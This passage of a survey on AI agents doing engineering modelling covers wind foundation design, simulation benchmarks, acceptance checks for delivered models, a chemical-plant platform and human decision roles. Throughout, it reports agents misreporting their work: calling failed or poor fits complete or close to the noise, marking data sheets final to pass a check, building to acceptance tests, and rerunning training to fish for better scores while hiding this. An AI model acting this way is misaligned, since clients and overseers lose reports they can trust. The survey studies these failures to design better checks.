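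| Capacity | 15% |
| Ease of construction | 15% |
| Fatigue life | 15% |

The search can end when a design scores at least 85 in total and at least 60 on every criterion. Yu and colleagues submitted only their best design, which scored 91.

### What the approval and the steel saving prove

Yu and colleagues call the threshold of 85 a "faithful predictor" of professional judgement because the submitted design gained approval. But one approval is very weak evidence. Even if only one in ten designs above the threshold could gain approval, a single submission would still have a one in ten chance. Nobody submitted a design below the threshold, and one might have been approved too.

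Yu and colleagues calibrated the reviewer on 11 real floating wind projects and report that the threshold of 85 is the 90th percentile among those that had passed regulatory review. About nine in ten of these approved projects therefore scored below it, which suggests that the threshold does not separate acceptable from unacceptable designs. This makes sense because more than half of the score depends on steel and cost, while a classification society checks safety and compliance with its rules. The threshold selects economical designs, and the checks on strength and stability happen earlier in the loop.

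As further evidence, the team scored the same projects using published classification rules and found a rank correlation of 0.717 between the two sets of scores. However, the team did both scorings itself, on the same projects it had used for calibration. It also reports high agreement for 89% of the projects, but no whole number of projects out of 11 comes to 89%.

The approval is external evidence, but it covers only the concept. The society's experts asked for clarifications in three rounds, first on the design rationale and stability, then on strength and fatigue, and finally on the moorings and extreme conditions. The team replied with additional analyses and revisions to the design. The system's complete log let the team trace each questioned number to the calculation that produced it. The approved foundation is therefore the result of both the loop and the expert review.

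Much of the engineering comes after approval in principle. A 17-megawatt floating foundation from the Chinese company Dongfang Electric received that approval from the same society in September 2024, but the society certified its detailed design only around August 2026, according to Xinhua's *东方电气17兆瓦漂浮式风电浮体设计通过权威认证* (2026). In between, engineers revised the design several times and simulated fatigue at the base of the tower and other critical points. The detailed review also covered the power cable, electrical equipment, fire protection and life-saving equipment.

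Yu and colleagues leave detailed design and construction to people. Their system accounts for fabrication limits only approximately and produces no plans for welding or for lifting parts in the shipyard. Those details may add steel, so the finished foundation could save less than 8.1%. Breaking waves would also require tests in a wave basin.

The reported cost saving adds little information because it was probably calculated from the steel saving, without a separate estimate. Cost per kilowatt falls from 19,800 to 18,197 yuan, which is also 8.1%, and multiplying TuQiang's cost by the ratio of the two steel figures gives exactly 18,197.

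TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation both belong to Yu's team, which is applying for patents on its work. Their involvement makes the figures for TuQiang more trustworthy, but it means the comparison was not independent. The team could also draw on lessons from two years of work on TuQiang.

People also chose the programs in advance, defined what each one may receive and return, and listed the remedies for failures. Together with calibrating the reviewer, this took about three person-months. The order of the phases is fixed, and established optimisers find the shapes and sizes, so the system, like ERA, is closer to a workflow than to an agent. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with a script that runs the same optimisers without a language model, which would show how much of the steel saving is due to the language model.

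### Newer language models and the low benchmark scores

EngiWorld and SimuVerity tested language models that companies have since replaced. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer ones. Most of its 26 tasks concern optical components and chips. In one, the agent designs a device, tuned with small heaters, that separates light of four wavelengths. Better separation can take more power, and the heat can disturb neighbouring channels.

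GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed 5 of the 26 tasks. To pass, a design had to be valid and reach at least 95% of every performance target. On the 16 tasks without a published design to follow, GPT-6 Astra always delivered a valid design, but only two met the targets. The best agents can now follow software and fabrication rules quite reliably, at least in this field, but their designs still often miss the required performance.

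The agents had about two hours per task, and the benchmark has no human result under the same limit. More time would probably help somewhat. GLM 5.3 Flash, a weaker language model, produced three valid designs out of 16 under the two-hour limit, and six when it had four hours and more trial evaluations.

Newer language models also lead Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for long professional tasks, but the best, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes only 45.9% of the 122 tasks. Sixteen of the tasks are in engineering, and the leaderboard doesn't score them separately.

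The same GPT-6 Astra did much better when people had prepared the tools. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked it to improve a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. When a balloon expands the stent, the metal strains most in the bends of its zigzag struts. GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 shape values and had 15 simulations of about two hours each. It reduced the strain measure by 32%, and the language model cost 19 dollars. Tosca, an industrial program for shape optimisation, achieved about a tenth with the same number of simulations.

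The agent used the simulation results to choose its changes. When the researchers secretly shuffled the strains between the bends, it targeted the wrong bends. They also tested one of the agent's earlier designs in a more detailed model that the agent had never seen, and the design had 14% lower strain than the original stent. However, the main result comes from a single complete run.

In this project, the agent wrote a short file with the values it wanted to change, and ordinary code built the shape, meshed it, ran the simulation and returned the results under the names the agent had used. People had written the simulation set-up and decided which parts of the shape could change. Starostina and colleagues divided the work this way because weaker language models accept wrong set-ups and report success. *MechFoundry* (2026) describes a similar division, with a fixed order of analysis steps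 and six points at which a person or a coding agent must approve proposals.

The low benchmark scores are therefore compatible with the successful designs. In EngiWorld, an agent has to manage the files of an unfamiliar project itself and pass every check. The wind foundation came from a toolchain that people built for this type of structure alone. The system could try many candidates, the team submitted only the best, and the society's experts allowed three rounds of corrections. Prepared interfaces also prevent most mistakes such as importing a drawing at the wrong scale or misnaming a column.

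Three person-months of work is easier to justify for a company that designs floating foundations for years than for an engineer who needs a single unusual bracket, so such systems will probably first benefit companies that design similar products repeatedly. In one-off projects, somebody still has to check each file as it passes from one program to the next.

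## How to check a model that an agent delivers

A client can't trust an agent's report that a model is finished. In EngiWorld, even the strongest agents declared most of their failed tasks complete. Companies that buy models from engineering offices already have a procedure for checking them. The client describes the device and supplies measurements, the office returns a model with a report, and the client tests the model before accepting it. Frochte and Schmidt replaced the engineering office with agents to find out what acceptance proves about a model.

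### Agents as suppliers

The agents had to build their models in Modelica, an open language for modelling physical systems, using ready-made parts from its library, such as springs, resistors and gears. Connections between these parts automatically obey conservation laws. For example, the currents at an electrical connection add up to zero.

Four of the five devices existed only in simulation: a mass on a spring, a sled with friction, an electric motor with a flywheel, and a battery-driven motor that turns a load through a gear. Frochte and Schmidt simulated each one with a hidden reference model and added random noise to the results. The descriptions were deliberately incomplete. The sled's, for instance, didn't mention friction, so the agent had to discover it in the data. The fifth device was a real switching magnet with laboratory measurements, and its builder acted as the client.

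Sixteen language models took part, each in a standard programming harness. They had one attempt per run and received no feedback. The acceptance consisted of several separate checks:

| Check | Method | A fault it found |
|---|---|---|
| Library rules | Compiler and a reading of the file | Six drive models with a home-made battery equation |
| Parameters | Code compares fitted values with known ones | A mass slightly more than 1% too low |
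| Behaviour | Code compares the simulation with the measurements | Errors several times larger than the noise |
| Physical invariant | Code tests a conservation law in one simulation | A motor that creates energy |
| Expert's reading | The builder judges the parts and their dimensions | A magnet model without its outer pole |
| File against report | Code compares reported values with those in the file | A file that still contained its starting values |

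For the simulated devices, the behaviour check allows a root-mean-square error of at most √2 times the standard deviation of the noise. The squares of the noise and the model error add, so a model passes if its own error is no larger than the noise. A run counted as solved if the model passed this check and followed the library rules. The six drive models with the home-made battery passed the behaviour check but broke the library rules, and none of their reports mentioned this. A client who looked only at the curves and the reports would have accepted all six.

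Two combinations, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, solved all four simulated tasks in every run. But some tasks had only three runs, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. Seven of the sixteen language models never reduced their error to the noise level on any task.

### Fits that missed their own data

The other nine language models made 138 runs on the simulated devices, of which 58 failed:

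| Reason for failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The model missed the data used for its calibration | 39 |
| The model broke the library rules or could not run | 11 |
| The model fitted the calibration data but failed on the validation data | 6 |
| The file did not contain the calibrated values | 2 |

In the 39 bad fits, the median error was 3.6 times the noise. The task stated the noise level and asked for the errors, so the agent only had to divide the error by the noise level to check the fit. In 23 of these runs, the agent mentioned an excessive error or a weakness in its report but delivered the model anyway. In another ten, it described the fit as close to the noise, although its own numbers contradicted this.

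Many of the bad fits came from how the agents filled in the applied force between samples. The agents received one sample every 0.05 seconds, and some joined the samples with straight lines, which turns a sudden push into a short ramp. Calibration then compensated for the wrong force with wrong parameters. In eight runs by three language models, the mass on the spring came out just over 1% too low. This small error mattered because the validation experiment pushed the mass at 0.3 hertz, close to its natural frequency of 0.32 hertz, where a small error in the mass changes the motion a lot. The fitted models' error in that experiment was about 12 times the noise.

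Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three cases in which agents had often failed, this time stating the threshold. In some runs they also told the agent to compare its errors with the threshold, repair the model if necessary, and report any remaining shortfall.

| Language model and device | Original task | With threshold | With threshold and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, mass on a spring | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
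| Claude Sonnet 5, sled | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8, sled | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Agents succeeded in 13 of 24 runs with a stated threshold and in none of the nine without one. The gain would probably be smaller where agents fail less often. The agents still had to work out what was wrong, and every successful run reconstructed the force with a better method than straight lines. But the reports improved even where the models did not, and none of them described an excessive error as close to the noise.

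### A drive that creates energy

One model passed the behaviour check even though it violated the conservation of energy. Qwen3.8, a language model small enough to run on an engineering office's own computers, built this model of the battery-driven motor. The motor model's error was at most 1.03 times the noise in the experiments the agent received, and it also passed five experiments that no agent had seen. But in the model of the first experiment, 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy went into the motor's coupling, where electrical power becomes mechanical power, and 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy came out.

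The current in the motor follows from the circuit equation

*V* = *Ri* + *L* d*i*/d*t* + *kω*,

where *V* is the battery voltage, *i* the current, *R* the resistance, *L* the inductance and *ω* the speed of the motor shaft. The last term is the voltage that the turning motor generates against the battery. The same constant *k* also determines the torque:

torque = *ki*.

The constants in the two equations must be equal because the electrical power that the coupling takes in, *kω* × *i*, must equal the mechanical power that it gives out, *ki* × *ω*. The Modelica library therefore provides the coupling as one part with a single constant. The agent had rebuilt it from separate blocks and calibrated two constants, *k*ₑ = 0.614 for the voltage and *k*ₜ = 1.158 for the torque. It mentioned the difference in its report and claimed that two different values were needed to fit the data.

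The measurements could not expose the error. Multiply the voltage, the resistance, the inductance and *k*ₑ by any number *c*:

*cV* = *cRi* + *cL* d*i*/d*t* + *ck*ₑ*ω*.

The factor *c* cancels, so the same current and speed still solve the equation. The torque *k*ₜ*i* is also unchanged, so the load turns exactly as before. Because the experiments recorded only the current and the speed, models with any value of *c* fit the data equally well. More measurements of these two quantities would not help determine *c*.

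For example, take a steady current of 20 amperes at a speed of 200 radians per second, and let *c* be one half. The resistance and the constant in the correct model are those of the hidden reference:

| | Correct model | Scaled model |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 240 V | 120 V |
| Resistance | 0.5 Ω | 0.25 Ω |
| Constant for the voltage, *k*ₑ | 1.15 | 0.575 |
| Constant for the torque, *k*ₜ | 1.15 | 1.15 |
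| *Ri* + *k*ₑ*ω* | 10 + 230 = 240 V | 5 + 115 = 120 V |
| Electrical power into the coupling | 4,600 W | 2,300 W |
| Mechanical power out of the coupling | 4,600 W | 4,600 W |

A power balance at the coupling exposes the error immediately. The mechanical power divided by the electrical power is

*k*ₜ*iω* / (*k*ₑ*ωi*) = *k*ₜ/*k*ₑ,

which must be 1. In the delivered model it was 1.885 at every moment. This check takes one simulation and needs no reference model. A data sheet would also have revealed the problem, because the model's battery voltage was far too low, and so would a single voltmeter reading.

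The model broke the library rules only because the agent had written its own equation for the battery's charge. If the agent had used a suitable library part instead, the model would have counted as solved. Such errors seem rare. Of 68 models with an electromechanical coupling, 64 used the library part, which can't create energy, and only this one failed the power balance.

### Different models that fit the same data

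Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when several different models fit the same data equally well. This can happen even if none of the models violates a law of physics. To model the losses in the battery-driven motor, some agents used damping that grows with speed and others used a constant friction torque. After start-up, the speed stayed within 15% of its average, so the damping torque varied by less than 3 newton metres, while the brake applied between 50 and 600 newton metres. Both kinds of model therefore passed. A test at very low speed could distinguish them, but it would require about four times the current.

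Frochte and Schmidt therefore accept any model that follows the rules and fits the data, even if its structure differs from the reference. Whether that difference matters depends on the client's plans. A client who wants to run the drive slowly needs to know which kind of loss the drive has.

A black-box model can also pass the behaviour check. A formula fitted to the data for the mass on the spring passed that check and all five unseen experiments, and only the library rules excluded the formula. When the researchers increased the mass or the spring's stiffness by half and made the same change in the agents' models, those models stayed accurate, but the formula's error was more than 270 times the noise. For the sled, only 6 of 19 models that had passed the behaviour check stayed accurate after such a change, because the original data did not determine the friction law.

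The researchers had no modified version of the magnet to test, so the magnet's builder read seven of the models without knowing which language model had produced each one. Two of them, one by Claude Opus 5 and one by Kimi K3, reproduced the measurements equally well. Claude's model had both magnetic poles, with radii within about 10% of the measured ones. Kimi's had only one pole and included the same air gap twice. The builder would adapt Claude's model to a new magnet by changing its dimensions, but would have to recalibrate Kimi's. Only one expert judged the seven models, so the result shows that such differences occur but not how often.

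The client can influence this too. When the builder supplied a scale drawing, four of the five models Claude Opus 5 made had a pole radius within 1% of the measured value. The radius was not stated in any text, so the agent must have read it off the drawing.

### Wind results that a client can recompute

Wind engineers simulate airflow around buildings, for example to find out whether pedestrians will be comfortable. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* presents UrbanWind-AgentBench, a benchmark of 200 such tasks, 30 of which the researchers used to test agents. Each task has a contract that lists what may vary between simulations, what must stay the same, and which files the agent must deliver.

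A delivery can earn up to 60 points for its structure, meaning complete, readable files with records of every run, and up to 40 for its numbers. In most tasks, a separate program checks the numbers by recomputing the results from the raw simulation output and comparing them with a reference that the agent never sees. A basic agent with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored at least 60 on 28 of the 30 tasks, but earned points for its numbers on only 6. Typically, the client would have received complete, readable files with results that nobody could reproduce.

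The researchers then gave the same language model a harness called WindPilot, which checks the work before the agent can submit it. Ordinary code compares the simulation settings with the contract and the reported numbers with the raw output. If these checks pass, the language model checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. WindPilot reports any problem to the agent and names the file concerned. With WindPilot, the agent earned points for its numbers on 17 tasks, and its average score rose from 62.5 to 72.5. It also needed fewer steps, and the code checks took only about 21 seconds per task.

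In one task, the simulation had recorded the wind at 20 times and 52 points, but the agent delivered values for only one of those times. The code reported the mismatch and the agent exported the data again. After this and other repairs, the delivery scored 90, compared with 30 for the basic agent. In another task, the code found nothing wrong, but the reviewing language model found that the heat from the ground did not match the contract. The agent corrected it and reran three simulations. This delivery earned 25 of the 40 points for its numbers, all for raw data and recomputation. It earned none of the other 15, which similar tasks award for agreement with the reference. A result that a client can recompute may therefore still be wrong.

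Without the checks, prompts that reminded the agent of the contract did not raise the score. This is consistent with the benefit of stating a threshold, because the basic agent already had the contract's thresholds. WindPilot raised the average score by 18.5 points on tasks about the incoming wind and other boundary conditions, but by only about one point on the longer flow simulations. Each task ran only once with each harness.

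A harness for Modelica similarly lets the agent submit a model only when simulation results support every requirement. *Beyond Executable Models (2026)* reports that the harness passed 202 of 232 tasks, compared with 187 for Claude Code with the same language model.

### An ammonia plant with the old pipes

Undetected mistakes do more damage when later work builds on them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten programming agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 95% of the requests when given one at a time but only 51% in chains, mainly because they missed their own mistakes. An outside check raised the share they completed in chains.

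A chemical plant has many such dependencies, since a change in output affects the simulation, the pipes, the vessels and the safety study. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) presents a platform that keeps all the design documents as linked text files and checks them with 466 rules. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 used it to produce a preliminary design for a plant to make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day. The design sessions cost 224 dollars.

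Schweidtmann then asked an agent to raise the capacity by 20%. In 49 minutes, it updated the simulation, the control settings, the cost estimate and many other files, and the rule checks found no errors. But the pipes and vessels still had their old dimensions, and none of the 466 rules compares the flow in a pipe with the pipe's size. If 20% more gas flows through the same pipe at the same density, it moves 20% faster and loses roughly 44% more pressure, because the loss grows with about the square of the speed. The agent itself reported that 36 pipes exceeded their design velocity, that much of the equipment needed resizing and that it would not trust its own cost estimate.

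Schweidtmann also planted faults in the original design. The rules found all 19 faults that Schweidtmann had written with them in mind, but only 4 of the 12 written by an agent that had not seen the rules. One of the missed faults was a relief valve set to open above its vessel's design pressure. The rules detected that a file had changed, but not that the new value was dangerous.

Reviewing agents found some problems that no rule covered, such as missing calculations for a burst tube in a heat exchanger. They also caught an agent that had marked data sheets as final to pass a check. But they ran on the same language model as the agents that designed the plant, and no independent engineer has reviewed the design.

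### What ordinary code can check

A rule that compares flow with pipe size would take little code, but somebody has to think of it first. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) reports the same problem in factory models. Agents built correct models in 207 of 243 attempts. Another 30 models ran normally but gave wrong answers, and testing whether the models could be built and run caught none of them.

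The researchers then wrote eight more general checks, for example that parts do not vanish and that nobody works at a stopped machine. These flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models, but also 21 of the 207 correct ones. Fifteen of the 16 wrong models had the same fault, a worker who counted as busy during a break, and the researchers already knew about it when they wrote the checks. They also planted 45 other faults. The eight checks caught 11 of these, while a comparison with a correct reference model caught 32.

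Code can also check a model's equations. MOOSE, an open program for simulating heat, stress and other physics, makes this fairly easy because its input file lists each term of the equations as a separate object. If the term for stored heat is missing, for example, the file describes a steady temperature instead of one that changes over time. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, wrote a program that compares these terms with the intended equations. Three language models wrote MOOSE files in a single attempt, and 41% to 60% of the files that ran described the wrong problem. When the researchers made 1,313 changes to the physics of correct files, the program flagged 1,286 and accepted none of the other 27.

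This program needs a correct statement of the intended equations. When a language model wrote the statement from its own reading of the request, the comparison sometimes led it to change correct code to match its misunderstanding. With an expert's statement, the comparison helped all four language models tested.

Asking a language model whether a simulation is acceptable is much less reliable than using fixed numerical checks. In *CFD Forge*, Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026) gave a language model the evidence from airflow simulations with 13 detectable faults, and it accepted 12 of them. With fixed numerical checks, none were accepted. The system mostly used the lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so a stronger model might do better. But a simple fixed rule reached the same verdicts as the full system, so there is little reason to leave this decision to a language model.

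An agent is also a poor judge of its own work. *False Summit and Silent Drift (2026)* describes an agent that modelled how a layer grows on a surface and left out the factor that stops growth once the surface is full. When the user questioned the result, the agent defended it with increasingly sophisticated arguments. A person found the missing factor and several other errors by reading the code.

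If no reference exists, a second model can serve as the check. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had agents rebuild a published model of a welding workshop with two different tools. The disagreement exposed an error in the overhead crane rules of the experts' original model. After the correction, the agents' models agreed with the original to within 1%. The versions written directly in Python each cost about two dollars and took a quarter of an hour, so a client could afford several. They would still share any error in the specification, as the early electrode models did when the written guide left a sign undefined.

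### A specification for the flood model

The town that needs flood warnings could put these lessons into its order. The numbers here are only examples:

| Requirement | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| In each of eight past floods, the forecast three hours ahead gives the peak to within 10 centimetres and one hour | Code |
| Rain equals outflow, evaporation and the change in stored water, to within 0.1% | Code |
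| Halving the time step changes no peak by more than 2 centimetres | Code |
| The town can recompute every reported peak from the raw output | Code |
| The catchment area and channel widths match the survey | Code |
| The drainage rates are realistic for the soil in each part of the catchment | Hydrologist |
| The model shows which parameters to change if someone fells the forest upstream | Hydrologist |

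The town should give the agent all of these limits, including the one for the time step. In CFD Forge, a user asked whether a result depended on the mesh but did not say how much change was acceptable, so the system could only answer "inconclusive".

But the town should keep the data from two or three of the floods to itself. *Building to the Test (2026)* describes programming agents that could query the acceptance tests while they worked. The agents produced a demonstration that passed the tests, but the software library the user had asked for was unusable or missing. An agent could similarly tune a flood model to eight known floods, and the model could then fail on the ninth.

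The data need an explanation too. If the rain gauge reports hourly totals, the town should say so, or an agent may treat each total as a reading at a single moment and draw straight lines between them. Absolute numbers are safer than comparisons. One of the factory tasks said that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase, and all nine agents that attempted the task doubled demand again.

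The hydrologist's checks cost the most, and the town can spend less on them by running the automatic checks first. A model that loses water or fails to reproduce the floods it was calibrated on can go back to the agent without the hydrologist reviewing it.

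## Which modelling decisions stay with people

The town's order for a flood model left two checks to a hydrologist. People keep such tasks for several reasons. An agent may do the task worse than a person would. The necessary facts may not be in any file, so somebody has to visit the site, take a measurement or find out what the client needs but has not mentioned. The decision may be about priorities and acceptable risk, so no calculation can show which answer is right. The law also requires a person to answer for some results.

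A better language model would take over more of the tasks that agents now do badly, but it would still lack measurements that nobody has taken and the authority to decide how much flooding a town should accept.

### The decisions behind a flood wall

Suppose the town now wants a wall along the river. An agent builds a model that calculates the water level in the river and the streets, with and without the wall. Somebody has to make these decisions along the way:

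| Decision | Why a person makes it | With a better language model |
|---|---|---|
| Which parameter makes the simulated flood recede too fast | Agents do this worse | The agent decides |
| Whether the bridge needs its own equations once water reaches the deck | Agents do this worse | The agent decides |
| Whether gravel has half filled the culvert under the railway | Nobody has recorded it | Somebody still has to look |
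| How deep the soft clay under the wall goes | Nobody has measured it | Somebody still has to drill, perhaps in fewer places |
| Whether the weekly market needs a gate in the wall | The client has not mentioned it | The agent may think to ask |
| How large a flood the wall should hold back | Priorities and risk | The council still chooses |
| Whether the wall may push more water onto the farms opposite | Priorities and risk | The council still chooses |

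The first two rows are based on how agents have performed so far. For example, the agents that calibrated CREST often adjusted the wrong parameter. Mesh cell size is not in the table because ordinary code can test it.

Some choices have no correct answer, such as how large a flood a wall should hold back. In any year, the river has a 1% chance of exceeding the hundred-year flood. If the years are independent, the chance that it overtops a wall built to that height at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The chance is 22% for a wall that holds back the 200-year flood and 5% for the 1,000-year flood. An agent can calculate these numbers and the cost of each wall, but it can compare that cost with the expected damage only after somebody has decided how much a life is worth. National rules may set the standard, in which case a government has already made the choice.

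Other choices seem purely technical but also involve risk. Suppose two values for the roughness of the river bed fit past floods equally well, but one gives a peak of 3.6 metres and the other 3.9. An engineer might use the value that gives the higher peak to be safe. An agent that picks either value without mentioning the other decides for the town whether to pay for another 30 centimetres of wall. If it reports both, the council can make that decision.

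Missing facts can become available without any progress in AI. Once somebody has surveyed the culvert and stored the result, later agents can use it, at least until a flood brings more gravel and makes the survey out of date.

### Who decides when agents do the work

The most detailed records of this division of work come from AI development. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team built a language model of that name for research and engineering. The developers analysed 769 task records from 56 participants. Of the 739 records that made clear whether participants used AI, 713 showed that they did. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope, 85.5% about methods or parameters, and 81.9% about acceptance criteria.

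However, agents proposed 64.6% of the methods. When a person made the final choice of method, they chose an agent's proposal about two thirds of the time. The records don't show how carefully people considered these proposals, or whether the agents would have chosen worse. The participants also reported on their own work, and the developers were presenting their own product.

Participants described the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks, and 76% of these tasks moved on because a person helped. In 35.2% of the tasks, the person supplied context or clarified the requirements, and in 34.7% they diagnosed the problem or changed the method. People edited part of the work in only 3.2% and took over completely in 0.7%. A better language model could do much of the diagnosis, but missing context has to come from a person or from better records. This division is rough because some of the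 context was probably in a file that the agent had not read.

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked 171 users of programming agents who should do each of 19 tasks. A score of 1 means the human alone, 3 means both equally, and 5 means the agent alone:

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a change is ready to ship | 1.71 |
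| Decide what a task must achieve | 1.88 |
| Define what counts as evidence that it works | 2.12 |
| Judge which information matters for a task | 2.75 |
| Review a change for gaps and risks | 3.01 |
| Split the work into pieces a person can review | 3.21 |
| Write the code and test it | 3.72 |
| Build throwaway prototypes | 4.17 |

People and agents now share the work of judging which information matters and dividing up tasks. In 2025 people did both, according to Ververs and colleagues' analysis of writings by four prominent developers. Four people are a weak baseline, and the 171 respondents are not a representative sample. The answers also show what developers prefer, which may differ from what agents can do.

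At Meta, engineers kept control of the score that the agents worked to improve. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that improved a program for ranking search suggestions, testing 1,097 changes in 31 days and keeping 325. In an earlier trial, the score had rewarded predicting clicks that were easy to predict anyway, and better scores did not reliably lead to more use of the search. The engineers replaced it with a score that followed actual use more closely. The resulting program raised the number of searches by 0.23% in a live test.

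The new program also showed suggestions more slowly. Speed was not part of the score, so the agents had no reason to report the delay, and the engineers had to decide whether the gain was worth the delay. An agent with access to the live results could probably have found the fault in the earlier score, but how much delay users should tolerate is a question of priorities.

*Agentic AI is here* (Møyner, Lie and colleagues, 2026) reports that at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that develops simulation software, an agent restructured part of an oil reservoir simulator in 30 minutes. The researchers first worked out a plan with the agent and reviewed the plan carefully, and the agent then changed 20 files without an error. It needed more supervision when writing code to generate grids for underground flow. That code could run without errors and still produce the wrong shapes, which an expert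 had to spot by looking at pictures. The researchers kept the useful parts of the code and discarded the rest.

Møyner and colleagues generally had better results when they defined the task clearly and let the agent plan the steps than when they supervised it more closely. When SINTEF built an interface for its urban flooding tool, a researcher reviewed every small step, and the team thinks this was probably inefficient. Another of their agents sets up reservoir simulations from a written description and asks the user when the description is ambiguous. The user still has to supply the missing fact, but doesn't have to know in advance that it matters.

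### Two tests of open-ended research

In all these projects, people set the direction. Two groups tested what happens when agents have to find it themselves.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a method for training language models. The test compared their methods with a recent one by human experts that neither agent had seen, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without a correction for slower training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the agent claimed one.

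Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its own.

The training data of two newer language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but they did not match it either. A lack of ideas therefore cannot be the only obstacle. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but stopped after several experiments failed. The test covers only one human method, and a different method might give a different percentage.

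In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days and $3,000 of language model use for each question. They did all the engineering without help and wrote complete papers. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

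The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, but tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half the money. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

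The graders knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, so their results show how agents fail at such work but not how often.

### How far AI research stands in for engineering

AI research is easier for agents than engineering in one respect, because the data and experiments are all on computers. An agent can test a training method by starting a run and reading the result a few hours later, but it needs somebody with a drilling rig to find out what is under a flood wall.

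In another respect research is harder, because it has to produce something new. Most engineers apply known methods to a new site, and those methods don't need to be original. An agent that can't invent a training method may still choose well between two standard river models.

Some of the failures do carry over. Several CREST agents stopped calibrating too early, much as the research agents left time and money unused. An agent that tests an idea on convenient data might also calibrate a flood model on the storms easiest to fit. These tests suggest that an engineer should decide when an agent has done enough, at least with the language models used.

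The tests provide little evidence about the other reasons for keeping a task with people, because researchers had already chosen the questions and no missing fact required a site visit.

### The dispute over engineering judgement

Engineers often use the word "judgement" for what agents cannot take over. DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that people will make a lasting contribution even if AI does nearly all scientific computer work better, faster and more cheaply than they do. Progress would then depend on choosing questions, access to the physical world, evidence for conclusions, and institutions with the authority to act.

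In a search for a material that survives extreme conditions, for example, agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce them to 40. The laboratory selects six to make but has enough instrument time to test only two. Somebody may have to choose between the material the researchers would learn most from and the one an urgent project needs.

DeBardeleben accepts that better agents would also be better at choosing and checking, but argues that reasoning cannot replace a measurement nobody has made, or give an agent the authority to accept a risk. This is convincing, but it does not show that people will still be needed for other parts of what engineers call judgement, such as choosing the right equations or noticing that a result looks odd.

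The argument for treating judgement as a skill is that people build it through experience. *Atria Dawn* reports that researchers applied the lessons of a failed run to the next project, while agents needed similar help again. Agents may also share blind spots, so running more of them may not produce a wider range of ideas.

By contrast, Møyner and colleagues argue that much expert work is more procedural than the experts like to admit. If so, fewer tasks require expert judgement with each new language model. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that agents completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of whole freelance projects including architecture and CAD, in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026.

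A test with heat conduction comes closer to what engineers mean by judgement. As Import AI describes it, the agent must determine the thermal properties of an unknown material. It has a simulator and the results of one heating experiment, and it can design four more. The simulator may be too coarse or may leave out a real effect, such as heat loss through the sides, but nobody tells the agent. When an effect was left out, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Claude Opus 4.8 had never noticed the missing correction in the electrode guide. Newer language models may therefore be learning to question a model that fits the data, though a laboratory sample is much simpler than a river.

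Experience may not remain a human advantage either. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent language models are the first to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes scientists writing some of their practical know-how into instruction files for agents. It also reports that Stanford researcher Gary Peltz picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, while Google's AI Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, but two of the AI system's did. Five drugs are weak evidence of who chooses better in general, and Google DeepMind was describing its own product.

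Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own office work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, support both sides. AI failed every task it was given in February, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the best language models in October. A flood model that was two thirds right would still need an engineer, and in November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six language models met the standard for an employee.

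The evidence suggests that the list of tasks people keep because agents do them worse is shrinking. Agents have taken over some of these tasks within a year, and no study here identifies one that must stay with people. Missing facts and choices about risk are different, because a more capable language model would still lack the missing measurements and the authority to decide which risks to accept.

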